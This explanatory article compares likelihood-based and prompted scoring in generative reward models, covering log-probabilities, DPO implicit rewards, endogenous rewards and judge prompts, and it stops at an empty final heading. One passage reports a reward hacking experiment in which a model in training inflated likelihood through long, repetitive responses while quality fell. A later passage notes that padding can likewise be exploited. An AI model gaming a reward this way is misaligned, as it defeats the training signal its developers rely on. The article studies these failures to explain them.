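# Agreement between likelihood-based and prompted judgements in generative reward models

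## What does it mean for a language model to score an answer?

A generative reward model is a language model that scores answers through its ordinary text output or its token probabilities, without a separately trained scoring layer. Developers use such models to rank candidate answers and to supply the reward signal when training other language models. They can score an answer by computing how probable its words are given the question, or by showing the model the question and answer and prompting it to judge how good the answer is. These two methods do not always rank answers the same way. Researchers sometimes use one as a substitute for the other, so it matters how closely they agree and what their agreement is evidence of.

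### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and that the software draws the next token from that distribution. The software produces a text by appending the token and repeating these steps.

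The same method gives a probability to a text that somebody else wrote. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the probability of a whole sequence as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Such products shrink quickly as the text gets longer. A fifty-token answer in which every token has probability one half has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, the same answer has a log-probability of about −34.7. A log-probability is never above zero, and more probable texts have log-probabilities closer to zero. A difference of 1 between two answers means one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

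Sampling an answer involves chance, but Lambert describes the log-probabilities behind it as static apart from minor numerical differences. Chauvin and colleagues observed such differences when they repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks. The log-probabilities fluctuated around an average because the hardware and the other requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic.

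### What a reward model is for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers to prompts, a reward model scores each answer with a number, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model takes the place of a person who would otherwise have to read every answer. Outside training, a developer can also use it to score several answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score.

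The usual reward model learns from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, with a label for which answer the annotator preferred (the "chosen" one) and which not (the "rejected" one). To build the model, developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into a single score *r*. They then fit the scores to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is

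P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores can rank answers to the same question but can't be compared across questions.

A generative reward model has no such layer and instead produces its score through the model's vocabulary. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues gave a language model a task and two answers, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the two tokens that stood for the answers. In a variant, the model wrote out some reasoning before the answer token. The researchers also trained their models on preference pairs, so training alone does not separate the two kinds of reward model. The survey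 *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides generative reward models into probability-based models, which yield a number, and critique-based ones, which yield a written judgement.

Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to trail ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks, but Mahan and colleagues found that theirs, once trained, matched ordinary ones on data like the training data and did considerably better on unfamiliar data. Developers of large models have adopted them despite the mixed results. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers dropped the separate scalar reward model and had the model in training grade answers itself against a rubric, a list of criteria. It also reports that Kimi K3's developers used a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks candidates in a tournament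 of two-way comparisons.

### Three scores for one answer

"Token probability" can refer to two different things in this field, which causes a lot of confusion. It helps to distinguish three scores.

Response likelihood is the log-probability the model assigns to the words of an answer, given the question. NVIDIA's developer guide *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* describes joining the question and a candidate answer into one text, running the model over it, and adding up the log-probabilities of only the answer's tokens. The model writes nothing and is not prompted to evaluate anything.

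Verdict probability uses a different prompt, which contains the question, the answer and a request for a judgement, such as whether the answer is correct, Yes or No. The developer reads the probability of the token "Yes", regardless of which token the model would generate. A prompt that compares two answers works the same way, and *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines the reward as the log-probability of the token naming the better answer. For Yes/No prompts, many researchers use the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Yes to the probability of No. Zero means the two are equally likely, and a positive number means Yes is more likely.

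To get a written verdict, the developer gives the model a judging prompt and uses its reply as the judgement, such as "Yes" or "8 out of 10". Some judges write a paragraph of criticism before the verdict.

Verdict probability and written verdict are both prompted judgements. Response likelihood is not, although it and verdict probability are both computed from the model's token probabilities. Response likelihood measures how likely the model is to continue the question with a given answer, while verdict probability measures how likely it is to continue a judging prompt with "Yes". The two are easy to confuse because the same formula can describe both. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive a reward for a whole answer that equals its scaled log-probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They point out that the probability of "Yes" after "Is the answer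 correct?" fits this formula if the question, the answer and the judging request together count as the prompt and "Yes" counts as the response. This is mathematically correct, but the formula then scores the word "Yes" rather than the answer.

Comparing the verdict probability with the written verdict tests a method of reading the model's judgement. If the prompt is the same, both express the same judgement, but the probability also distinguishes a Yes at 60% from a Yes at 99%, both of which are written as "Yes". Comparing response likelihood with either kind of prompted judgement instead tests whether two different quantities are correlated.

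Comparisons between ways of reading a model's judgement rarely change only the reading method. Mahan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, pick the preferred answer from pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset without further training. It picked correctly 52.25% of the time when it gave the answer token directly, barely better than chance, and 67.75% of the time when it reasoned in writing first. The reasoning adds text that the verdict then depends on, so the 15.5-point gap can't be attributed to the reading method alone.

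Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrated the gap between direct probabilities and prompted reports with an example of subject-verb agreement. One can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after the words "The keys to the cabinet". One can also quote those words in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities. A model that performed the second task perfectly would give identical distributions both times, but nothing in the way a model is built guarantees this. In their experiments on language models of the time, the distributions differed, and the match generally got worse as the prompted task became less like plain word prediction. Grading an answer is very different from word prediction, so there is little reason to assume that prompted grades will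 match direct probabilities.

### The noble-gas example

Consider the question "Name a noble gas" and six candidate answers. All the numbers below are invented. They serve as the running example.

| Answer | Correct? | Response likelihood (log-probability) | Verdict log-odds (Yes against No) | Written rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helium | yes | −0.9 | 5.0 | 10 |
| argon | yes | −1.2 | 5.5 | 10 |
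| xenon | yes | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10 |
| oxygen | no | −3.5 | −3.0 | 2 |
| sodium | no | −6.5 | −4.5 | 1 |
| oganesson | yes | −9.0 | 2.0 | 8 |

Converting the log-probabilities back to probabilities shows that the model would answer "helium" about 41% of the time and "argon" about 30%. The three scores agree for most pairs of answers. For example, in a preference pair where helium is the chosen answer and oxygen the rejected one, all three scores rank helium higher.

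The exception is oganesson, a synthetic element in the same column of the periodic table as helium. It is a correct answer, but hardly anybody gives it, and its probability in the example is about one in 8,000. Response likelihood ranks it last, below the wrong answers oxygen and sodium, and oxygen is about 245 times as probable. Both prompted judgements rank it fourth, below the familiar noble gases and well above the two wrong answers. A reward based on response likelihood would push a model towards "oxygen" and away from "oganesson".

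The two prompted judgements also differ slightly from each other. Argon has a little higher log-odds than helium, but helium, argon and xenon all get a written rating of 10 because the ratings are rounded.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, call a model a generator when it answers questions and a validator when it judges answers. Their example question, "What's an example of a noble gas?", has seven correct answers. The generator's probabilities over answers must sum to one, so a higher probability for helium leaves less for the others. A perfect validator, however, would give Yes a probability near 1 for all seven. There is also no single right way for a generator to divide its probability. Some researchers want it spread evenly over the correct answers, while others want it to follow how often each answer appears in real text.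 Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that we should not generally expect the two scores to match, or even to correlate linearly, without a correction for competition between answers and for how common each answer is.

### Why researchers compare the routes

Part of the reason is the compute each method needs. Response likelihood takes one pass of the model over existing text, and a verdict probability without written reasoning takes about the same. Written verdicts can take far more, since the strongest judges write long critiques and developers sample them many times. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe this as a large share of the compute used in each training step.

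A written verdict is easier to obtain than a response likelihood because it works through any chat interface. Response likelihood requires the probabilities of text that the developer supplies. According to NVIDIA's guide, this takes a type of connection that returns the input with its log-probabilities, which ordinary chat connections do not offer. Many companies provide few log-probabilities or none. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable model connections on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each position. That is usually enough to compare Yes with No, but not to score an answer like oganesson, whose first token may well fall outside the top 20.

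Access to log-probabilities varies among commercial providers. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never provided them and Google gives only the top 20. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers got some from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning switched off, along with a number of server errors, so the article goes too far in saying that OpenAI stopped providing them for its GPT-5 models.

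Researchers may therefore be tempted to use whichever score is available in place of the other. Li and colleagues proposed replacing a prompted judge with a reward computed from a model's own log-probabilities. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces a checking program with the log-probability of a reference answer, and reports that this was the only reward tested that worked well both in mathematics and on long answers that no program can check. This is safer than scoring the model's own output, because the reference answer is known to be good. Rodriguez and colleagues use a model's verdicts to correct its likelihoods, training it so that the likelihoods, adjusted for how common the wording is, rank answers in the same order as the verdicts.

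A swap can also make responses worse. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model in training earned a bonus for responses that were probable given the request, if they had first passed an automatic check. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, as intended, but response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and were full of repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is very easy to predict.

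## How is an answer scored by its own probability?

Researchers compute response likelihood by adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, averaging them, or comparing them with the log-probabilities from a second model. These methods can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, so agreement with prompted judgements depends partly on which one researchers use.

### Adding up the tokens

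For a question x and an answer y made of n tokens, the summed log-probability is

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The last token in the sum should be the end-of-sequence marker, a special token that marks the end of the text. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) points out that the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one only if the product of token probabilities for each text includes this marker. Without it, the score for "neon" measures how likely the reply is to begin with "neon", whatever comes next. If a model stops after "neon" half the time, leaving out the marker raises the score by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

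The sum of an answer's token log-probabilities ranks answers by how often the model would produce each one word for word. No log-probability is above zero, so an extra token can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged, and long answers tend to score badly whatever their quality. This bias against length matters less when the scored text is fixed, as in *GeneralThinker* (2026), where the reward for a piece of reasoning is the summed log-probability of a known correct answer placed after it.

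### Averaging over the tokens

The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. This can reverse the ranking of two answers to the same question, as an invented example shows.

| Answer | Tokens | Mean log-probability per token | Summed log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −0.5 | −10 |
| B | 60 | −0.4 | −24 |

The sum is 14 higher for A, so the model is about 1.2 million times as likely to write A as B. The mean is higher for B because B's tokens are more predictable on average. Their typical probability (the geometric mean) is 67%, against 61% for A's. Some researchers report perplexity, which *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* defines as the exponential of minus the mean. It is 1.65 for A and 1.49 for B. Lower perplexity is better, so it always ranks answers the same way as the mean.

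The same work distinguishes two ways of averaging over a whole dataset. One divides the total log-probability by the total number of tokens, so long answers count for more. For A and B together, this gives −34/80, or −0.425. The other averages the means of the individual answers, which gives −0.45.

Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length but lets padding raise the score. Suppose we append ten highly predictable tokens to A, each with a log-probability of −0.1. The sum falls from −10 to −11, but the mean rises from −0.5 to about −0.37 and overtakes B's. A model in training can exploit this by repeating itself, much as happened in the instruction-following experiment described earlier.

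Researchers still use the mean log-probability when they have to compare texts of very different lengths. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) samples several solutions to a problem, keeps those that pass a check, and uses the mean log-probability to set each one's weight. The check limits the damage from padding because it removes fluent but wrong solutions before the weighting step.

### Comparing two models

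The implicit reward comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model should earn a high reward r, but it pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a copy of the model from before preference training. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that strikes the best balance has the probabilities

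p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it can't be computed in practice. But it depends only on the question, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels when both answers respond to the same question. DPO therefore fits the first term directly to the preference pairs. That term is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model.

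The noble-gas example shows how much the implicit reward can differ from response likelihood. Suppose the reference model has the log-probabilities given earlier, −0.9 for helium and −9.0 for oganesson, preference training changes them to −1.1 and −7.0, and β is 0.1. Helium's implicit reward is then −0.02 and oganesson's is 0.20. Oganesson ranks first because the implicit reward measures how much training raised or lowered an answer's probability, even though the trained model is still about 365 times as likely to answer "helium".

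With the log-ratio, a longer answer does not automatically score lower, because a token that has the same probability under both models adds nothing. It may even score higher. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* that their reward models tended to give long answers higher scores, and subtracted an amount proportional to the answer's length to compensate.

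The sign of an implicit reward does not show whether an answer is good. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, to summarise Reddit posts. The implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both fell during training, while the gap between them widened. They fell because, for text sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is minus a measure of the distance between that model and the trained one. This average starts at zero and has to drop as the models move apart.

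Rearranging the DPO formula once more shows what response likelihood means in a model trained this way:

β log p(y | x) = r(x, y) + β log p_ref(y | x) − β log Z(x).

For answers to the same question, the trained model's log-probability thus combines the reward with the answer's log-probability under the reference model. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for β = 1. Even after perfect preference training, ranking answers by response likelihood would not rank them by reward unless the reference model gave them equal probability.

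### Deriving a reward from a single model

The implicit reward requires two models and a set of preference pairs. In June 2025, Li and colleagues proposed the endogenous reward, which requires neither. They compute it from the logits of a single model trained on next-token prediction. Their derivation uses ideas from reinforcement learning and has four steps.

They first describe writing as a series of decisions. At each point the state s is the question plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. Every token earns some reward. The ideal writer maximises the total reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number α, for keeping its choices varied. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for writing token a now plus everything the writer can expect to earn afterwards, bonus included. This is called a soft Q-function. The value of a state is

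V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

with the sum running over all possible next tokens. The ideal writer then chooses token a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α).

The second step compares this with a language model. The formula is the softmax, with Q where the logits would be. Li and colleagues also consider inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. They show that, for a fixed collection of texts, its objective becomes

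Σ [Q(s, a) − α log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)],

where the outer sum runs over every token in the collection. This is also the objective of next-token prediction, again with Q in place of the logits. Logits that solve one problem therefore solve the other, and one may read them as a soft Q-function.

The third step recovers the reward for a single token. The soft Bellman equation states that Q is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Solving it for the reward is what the inverse soft Bellman operator does:

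r(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1}).

Here h numbers the tokens, and the value after the end marker is zero. The softmax formula also implies that Q(s_h, a_h) equals α log π(a_h | s_h) + V(s_h). Substituting this in gives

r(s_h, a_h) = α log π(a_h | s_h) + V(s_h) − V(s_{h+1}).

Finally, they add up the rewards of all the tokens. The value that one token's reward subtracts is the value that the next token's reward adds, so everything between the first state and the last cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It leaves

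R(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x),

the summed log-probability of the answer, scaled by α, plus a term that depends only on the question.

An invented answer of one word and an end marker, with α = 1, shows the cancellation in numbers.

| Token | Logit | Value before | Log-probability | Value after | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 6.0 | −2.5 |
| end marker | 5.2 | 6.0 | −0.8 | 0 | 5.2 |

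The token rewards add up to 2.7. So do the two log-probabilities, −1.3 in total, and the initial value of 4.0.

Much of this was already known. Rafailov and colleagues concluded in 2024 that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Blondel and colleagues obtain an exact one-to-one correspondence between logits and token rewards from the chain rule of probability, which expresses the probability of a text as a product over its tokens. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a simpler result in a more general setting, that the log-probabilities of the observed behaviour always solve the inverse problem by themselves, with every state's value equal to zero. The true reward differs from this solution only by a shaping term, which moves reward between steps without changing which behaviour is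 best.

### Rankings within and across questions

V(x) is the same for every answer to a given question, so the endogenous reward ranks those answers exactly as summed log-probability does, ties included. If V(x) is 12 for the noble-gas question, helium gets 11.1, oxygen 8.5 and oganesson 3.0. Oxygen scores 5.5 higher than oganesson, the same margin as under summed log-probability. Within each question, the two measures therefore have the same rank correlation with a prompted judgement.

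The two scores can rank answers to different questions differently. Suppose a second question has a V(x) of 2 and an answer with a log-probability of −0.2. That answer's endogenous reward is 1.8, below oganesson's 3.0, although its log-probability is much higher. A correlation pooled over all question-answer pairs could therefore differ between the two scores.

Comparisons across questions are also suspect because adding a constant to every logit at a given position leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues calls this constant a free parameter in the logits. Adding 10 to all the logits at the first position in the table above would raise the total reward from 2.7 to 12.7 without changing any prediction. Next-token training scores only the predictions, so it does not determine V(x). The split of the reward between tokens is just as arbitrary, since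 adding 10 at the second position instead would change the two token rewards to −12.5 and 15.2 and leave the total at 2.7.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight instead of using the plain sum, on the grounds that early tokens influence what follows. In most experiments, each token counted 0.95 times as much as the one before, so the 20th token had a weight of 0.38 and the 100th had 0.006. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the factor was 0.93, and the weight stopped falling at 0.03, which it reached at the 50th token.

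With unequal weights, the values no longer cancel. In the two-token example, a factor of 0.95 makes the total −2.5 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 2.44. Adding 10 to all the logits at the second position lowers the total to 1.94, even though every probability stays the same. The benchmark results therefore come from a score that depends partly on arbitrary features of the logits and can rank two answers to the same question differently from their summed log-probability.

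A small change would fix this. Chen and colleagues include the discount factor in the token reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, they subtract 0.95 · V(s_{h+1}), where Li and colleagues subtract V(s_{h+1}). If the tokens are weighted by the same discount factor, the values cancel again, leaving a weighted sum of log-probabilities plus V(x). In the example, this gives 2.74 with or without the added 10.

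### Is the probability of "Yes" a special case?

Li and colleagues apply their formula to verifiers that score an answer by the probability of "Yes", treating the answer as part of the prompt. The endogenous reward of "Yes" is then α times its log-probability plus the value of that judging prompt.

The verifier can rank answers differently from the endogenous reward that is supposed to contain its score, because getting from the reward to the score means dropping the value term. This is harmless when the value is the same for all candidates, but here the value differs because each candidate answer is part of the prompt. For example, helium and argon have log-odds of 5.0 and 5.5, which correspond to log-probabilities for "Yes" of about −0.007 and −0.004. If the value is 9.3 for helium's judging prompt and 9.0 for argon's, the endogenous reward ranks helium first, while the probability of "Yes"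 ranks argon first.

Log-odds avoid the problem because the value term cancels when the endogenous reward of "No" is subtracted from that of "Yes" after the same judging prompt. The difference is α times the log-odds. The theory therefore supports using log-odds, but only to compare two verdicts on the same answer.

The larger difficulty is that the shared formula then scores "Yes" after a judging prompt, not the answer after its question. No equation in the derivation connects these two probabilities. Two models could give identical probabilities to every answer after an ordinary question, while one nearly always continues a judging prompt with "Yes" and the other with "No". Both would satisfy the soft Bellman equation. In a real model the same weights produce both sets of probabilities, so training that changes one will often change the other, but only experiments can show how much and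 in which direction. Zhou and colleagues compared a model's implicit reward with its own prompted judgements and found that they preferred different answers in about half of the pairs.

Response likelihood can be computed with instructions in the prompt without becoming a judgement. Li and colleagues also steered their reward by describing the desired kind of answer in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's question. The instructions changed the context, but the scored tokens were still the answer's own.

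### The expert assumption

The algebra holds for any language model, including one trained on spam. Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2024 that the reward for which a model is optimal "may not be smooth or well-behaved". To connect that reward with good answers, Li and colleagues assume that an expert wrote the training text to maximise the true reward, with the same bonus for variety as the ideal writer in the derivation.

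Under that assumption they prove an error bound. Take two answers to the same question and let each reward predict, through the Bradley–Terry formula, how likely the first is to be preferred. The prediction from the endogenous reward differs from the prediction from the true reward by at most

αHε/2,

where H is the maximum length in tokens and ε is the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probability for any token in any context. The proof is short. For two answers to one question, the difference in true reward is α times the difference in the expert's log-probabilities, and the endogenous reward has the model's log-probabilities in the same place. Each answer contributes an error of at most αHε, and the Bradley–Terry curve is never steeper than one quarter, so the two errors together shift the prediction by at most a quarter of 2αHε.

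The bound is loose for answers of ordinary length. With α = 1 and a gap ε of 0.01, or about 1% in each token's probability, it allows an error of 0.5 for a 100-token answer, so a true preference of 90% could come out as 40%. At 200 tokens the bound reaches 1 and restricts nothing, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Also, ε is a worst case over the whole vocabulary. If the expert would use some rare token one time in a million and the model gives it a probability of one in a hundred million, ε is at least 4.6.

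In a second theorem, Li and colleagues show that the shortfall against the expert of a model trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward grows at most in proportion to H, whereas their bound for the original model grows with H². Both are upper limits, so the comparison does not prove that the trained model is better. Without a bonus for variety, the best policy for the endogenous reward is to always give the single most probable answer, which is "helium" in the running example. With the bonus at its original weight α, the best policy is the original model. The reward can sharpen a model's existing tendencies, but it has no source of information about which of them are good. Li and colleagues point out that a second round of the procedure would change nothing.

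If the expert assumption fails, the endogenous reward is still well defined, but it no longer estimates the true reward. Under that assumption, an answer that writers give k times as often as another must have a reward α log k higher. In the running example, oxygen is about 245 times as probable as oganesson, so its reward must be 5.5α higher. It is more sensible to conclude that the writers were not maximising correctness alone. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) similarly observed that training text comes from people with many different goals and levels of skill. They argue that a model should be able to recognise a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Under the expert assumption, text split evenly between the misconception and the truth would give both the same reward.

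Better prediction does not fix this. As a model improves, its probabilities approach those of the people who wrote the text, and ε shrinks towards zero. The bound then guarantees an accurate estimate of whatever reward would make those people's behaviour optimal, including their mistakes. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism for chains of reasoning, where they find that the endogenous reward measures statistical likelihood, not whether each step follows from the last. Li and colleagues also warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful output that fits its learned patterns, and they suggest correcting it periodically with feedback from people or from fixed rules.

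The assumption is more plausible for a model fine-tuned on carefully chosen answers than for one trained on the open web. But chat models have usually had preference training as well, in which case the result from DPO applies. For answers to the same question, the reward extracted from such a model's logits is, at best, the reward from preference training plus a multiple of the log-probability under the reference model. Patterns in the original training text therefore still affect the score.

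## How is an answer scored by asking for a verdict?

To score an answer by prompted judgement, a developer writes a judge prompt and turns the model's reply into a number. A model that writes "8" as its rating has also assigned a probability to every other rating. In most experiments, scores that use these probabilities rank answers more accurately than the written ratings, largely because written ratings often tie.

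### What the judge prompt asks

A typical judge prompt contains the question, the answer, a role for the model, a criterion and instructions on the form of the verdict. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) used prompts like this for summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translation, and each ends by asking only for a score within a stated range.

The prompt can ask for Yes or No instead of a rating, either on the whole answer or on one requirement at a time. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show the judge a question, an answer and a single criterion from a rubric. The answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it satisfies.

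Generative verifiers, which are language models that check solutions to mathematics or programming problems, also rely on Yes/No prompts. The score is the probability of "Yes". A developer can prompt an ordinary model or first train it, with the usual next-token objective, on examples that end in the right verdict. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to open-ended answers by asking whether a response is good. Researchers use "GenRM" (generative reward model) both for verifiers that score one answer and for models that choose between two, like the one Mahan and colleagues built.

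A prompt that shows two answers asks the judge either to rate both or only to name the better one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call these pairwise scoring and pairwise ranking. Any of these prompts can also ask for written reasoning, which affects the verdict only if the judge writes it before the verdict.

The wording can matter as much as the format. Liu and colleagues tested three wordings with two small judges, three datasets and two rating scales. They measured agreement with human labels by Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings are identical. It averaged 0.32 for the default wording, 0.30 for one that asked the judge to be critical and 0.23 for one with a rubric. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that wording had much less effect when GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B judged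 solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Rankings from different prompt templates correlated above 0.9. The two results are compatible because the mathematics experiment compared the rankings with each other, not with human labels. It also averaged 64 judgements per answer, which removes most of the random variation.

### Repeated samples and swapped answers

A judge's ratings of the same response can vary widely from one sample to the next. Girrbach and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a collection of preference pairs, and had 12 judges rate each response ten times. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens somewhat more than the model's own probabilities do. For the most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, only 70–80% of ratings matched the most frequent rating for the same response. For Llama 8B and Prometheus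 7B, the figure was 40–50%.

A developer can avoid the randomness by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding), or reduce it by combining several samples. With enough samples, a majority vote over ratings gives the same result as greedy decoding, so it discards the information in the less likely ratings, which an average keeps. With Yes/No verdicts, the share of Yes votes estimates the probability of "Yes".

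A judge comparing two answers may also favour whichever comes first. Developers usually run the prompt twice, swapping the answers, and combine the results. Suppose a judge picks answer A with probability 0.55 when A comes first and 0.20 when it comes second. The most likely written verdicts are A in the first run and B in the second, which a common rule records as a tie. Adding the probabilities gives A 0.75 and B 1.25, so B wins. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds probabilities across the two orders in this way, with a tie as a third possible outcome.

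### The expected rating

For Yes/No prompts, some developers replace the log-odds with the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No. Both scores rank answers in the same order.

For ratings, the usual alternative to the written number is the expected rating,

expected rating = Σ k · p(k),

where k runs over the allowed ratings and p(k) is the probability of each. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses this weighted sum as the judge's score in place of the most likely number. Here are invented probabilities for four of the noble-gas answers.

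| Answer | p(2) | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | p(10) | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 10 | 9.92 |
| helium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 | 9.90 |
| xenon | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 10 | 9.65 |
| oganesson | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.85 |

Oganesson's expected rating is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 7 + 0.45 × 8 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.05 × 10 = 7.85. The three familiar gases all receive a written rating of 10, but their expected ratings differ. Computing the expected rating this way takes only one pass of the model. Averaging many sampled ratings would approach the same value more slowly, and for oganesson the average of 64 samples would still typically be off by about 0.2.

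Ranking answers by expected rating instead of most likely rating can also reverse their order. If a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 0.4, a 4 with probability 0.3 and a 3 with probability 0.3, its most likely rating is 8 but its expected rating is 5.3. An answer that gets a 7 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1 has a lower most likely rating, 7, but a higher expected rating, 6.9.

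The formula works only if the probabilities of the ratings add up to one, but some probability goes to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence. If the ratings have a combined probability of 0.8, an answer that deserves an 8 gets 6.4. TrustJudge therefore normalises the probabilities, which the earlier method G-Eval did not do. TrustJudge's printed formula applies the softmax to the probabilities themselves, which would turn a certain 5 out of 5 into about 3.5. The accompanying text describes applying the softmax to logits, which gives the right score.

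### Which tokens count as a verdict

A model can express "No" with several tokens, including "no", "NO" and versions with a space in front. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for each verdict. They found that 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including " not" and " November", match "No" if one checks only how they begin. Counting these tokens could distort the score, but it made almost no difference in their experiments because the tokens had very little probability where the verdict comes. Switching from loose to exact matching changed their measure of ranking quality by at most 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

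They also checked what happens when a commercial provider returns only the 20 most probable tokens. The change was even smaller, below 0.0001. At most 7 of 4,883 answers had neither verdict among the top 20 tokens. They gave those answers a neutral score of 0.5.

When a model refuses to judge or replies in another format, it gives no written verdict, and the developer has to decide how to count the reply. This choice can largely determine the measured accuracy. Xie and colleagues tested Rubric-RM-8B, a model that compares two answers, on their general-purpose dataset, PointRubric. The model gave a readable preference for only 39.6% of pairs. Its accuracy was 57.5% on those pairs, but 22.8% overall if unreadable replies counted as wrong.

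Forced-choice scoring, which compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", always yields a number, which is convenient but can hide a failure. Suppose a model is about to refuse and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.003 and "No" a probability of 0.001. The log-odds are 1.1, which looks like 75% confidence in "Yes", although the model would output neither word 99.6% of the time. Developers can catch such cases by recording the total probability of the verdict tokens.

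Girrbach and colleagues found a severe format failure with Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically as a judge. It chose the preferred answer in 66% of pairs when it wrote ratings from 1 to 10, but its average accuracy was 7% with the probability of "yes" and zero with the expected rating. Guessing would give 50%, so the two low figures must mostly reflect missing scores. Girrbach and colleagues say the model did not follow the new prompts. Wang, Zhang and Choi used a different prompt to compute expected ratings from Prometheus-2-7B and reached 75.2% on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. The failure therefore came from the combination of model and prompt.

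### Written ratings against expected ratings

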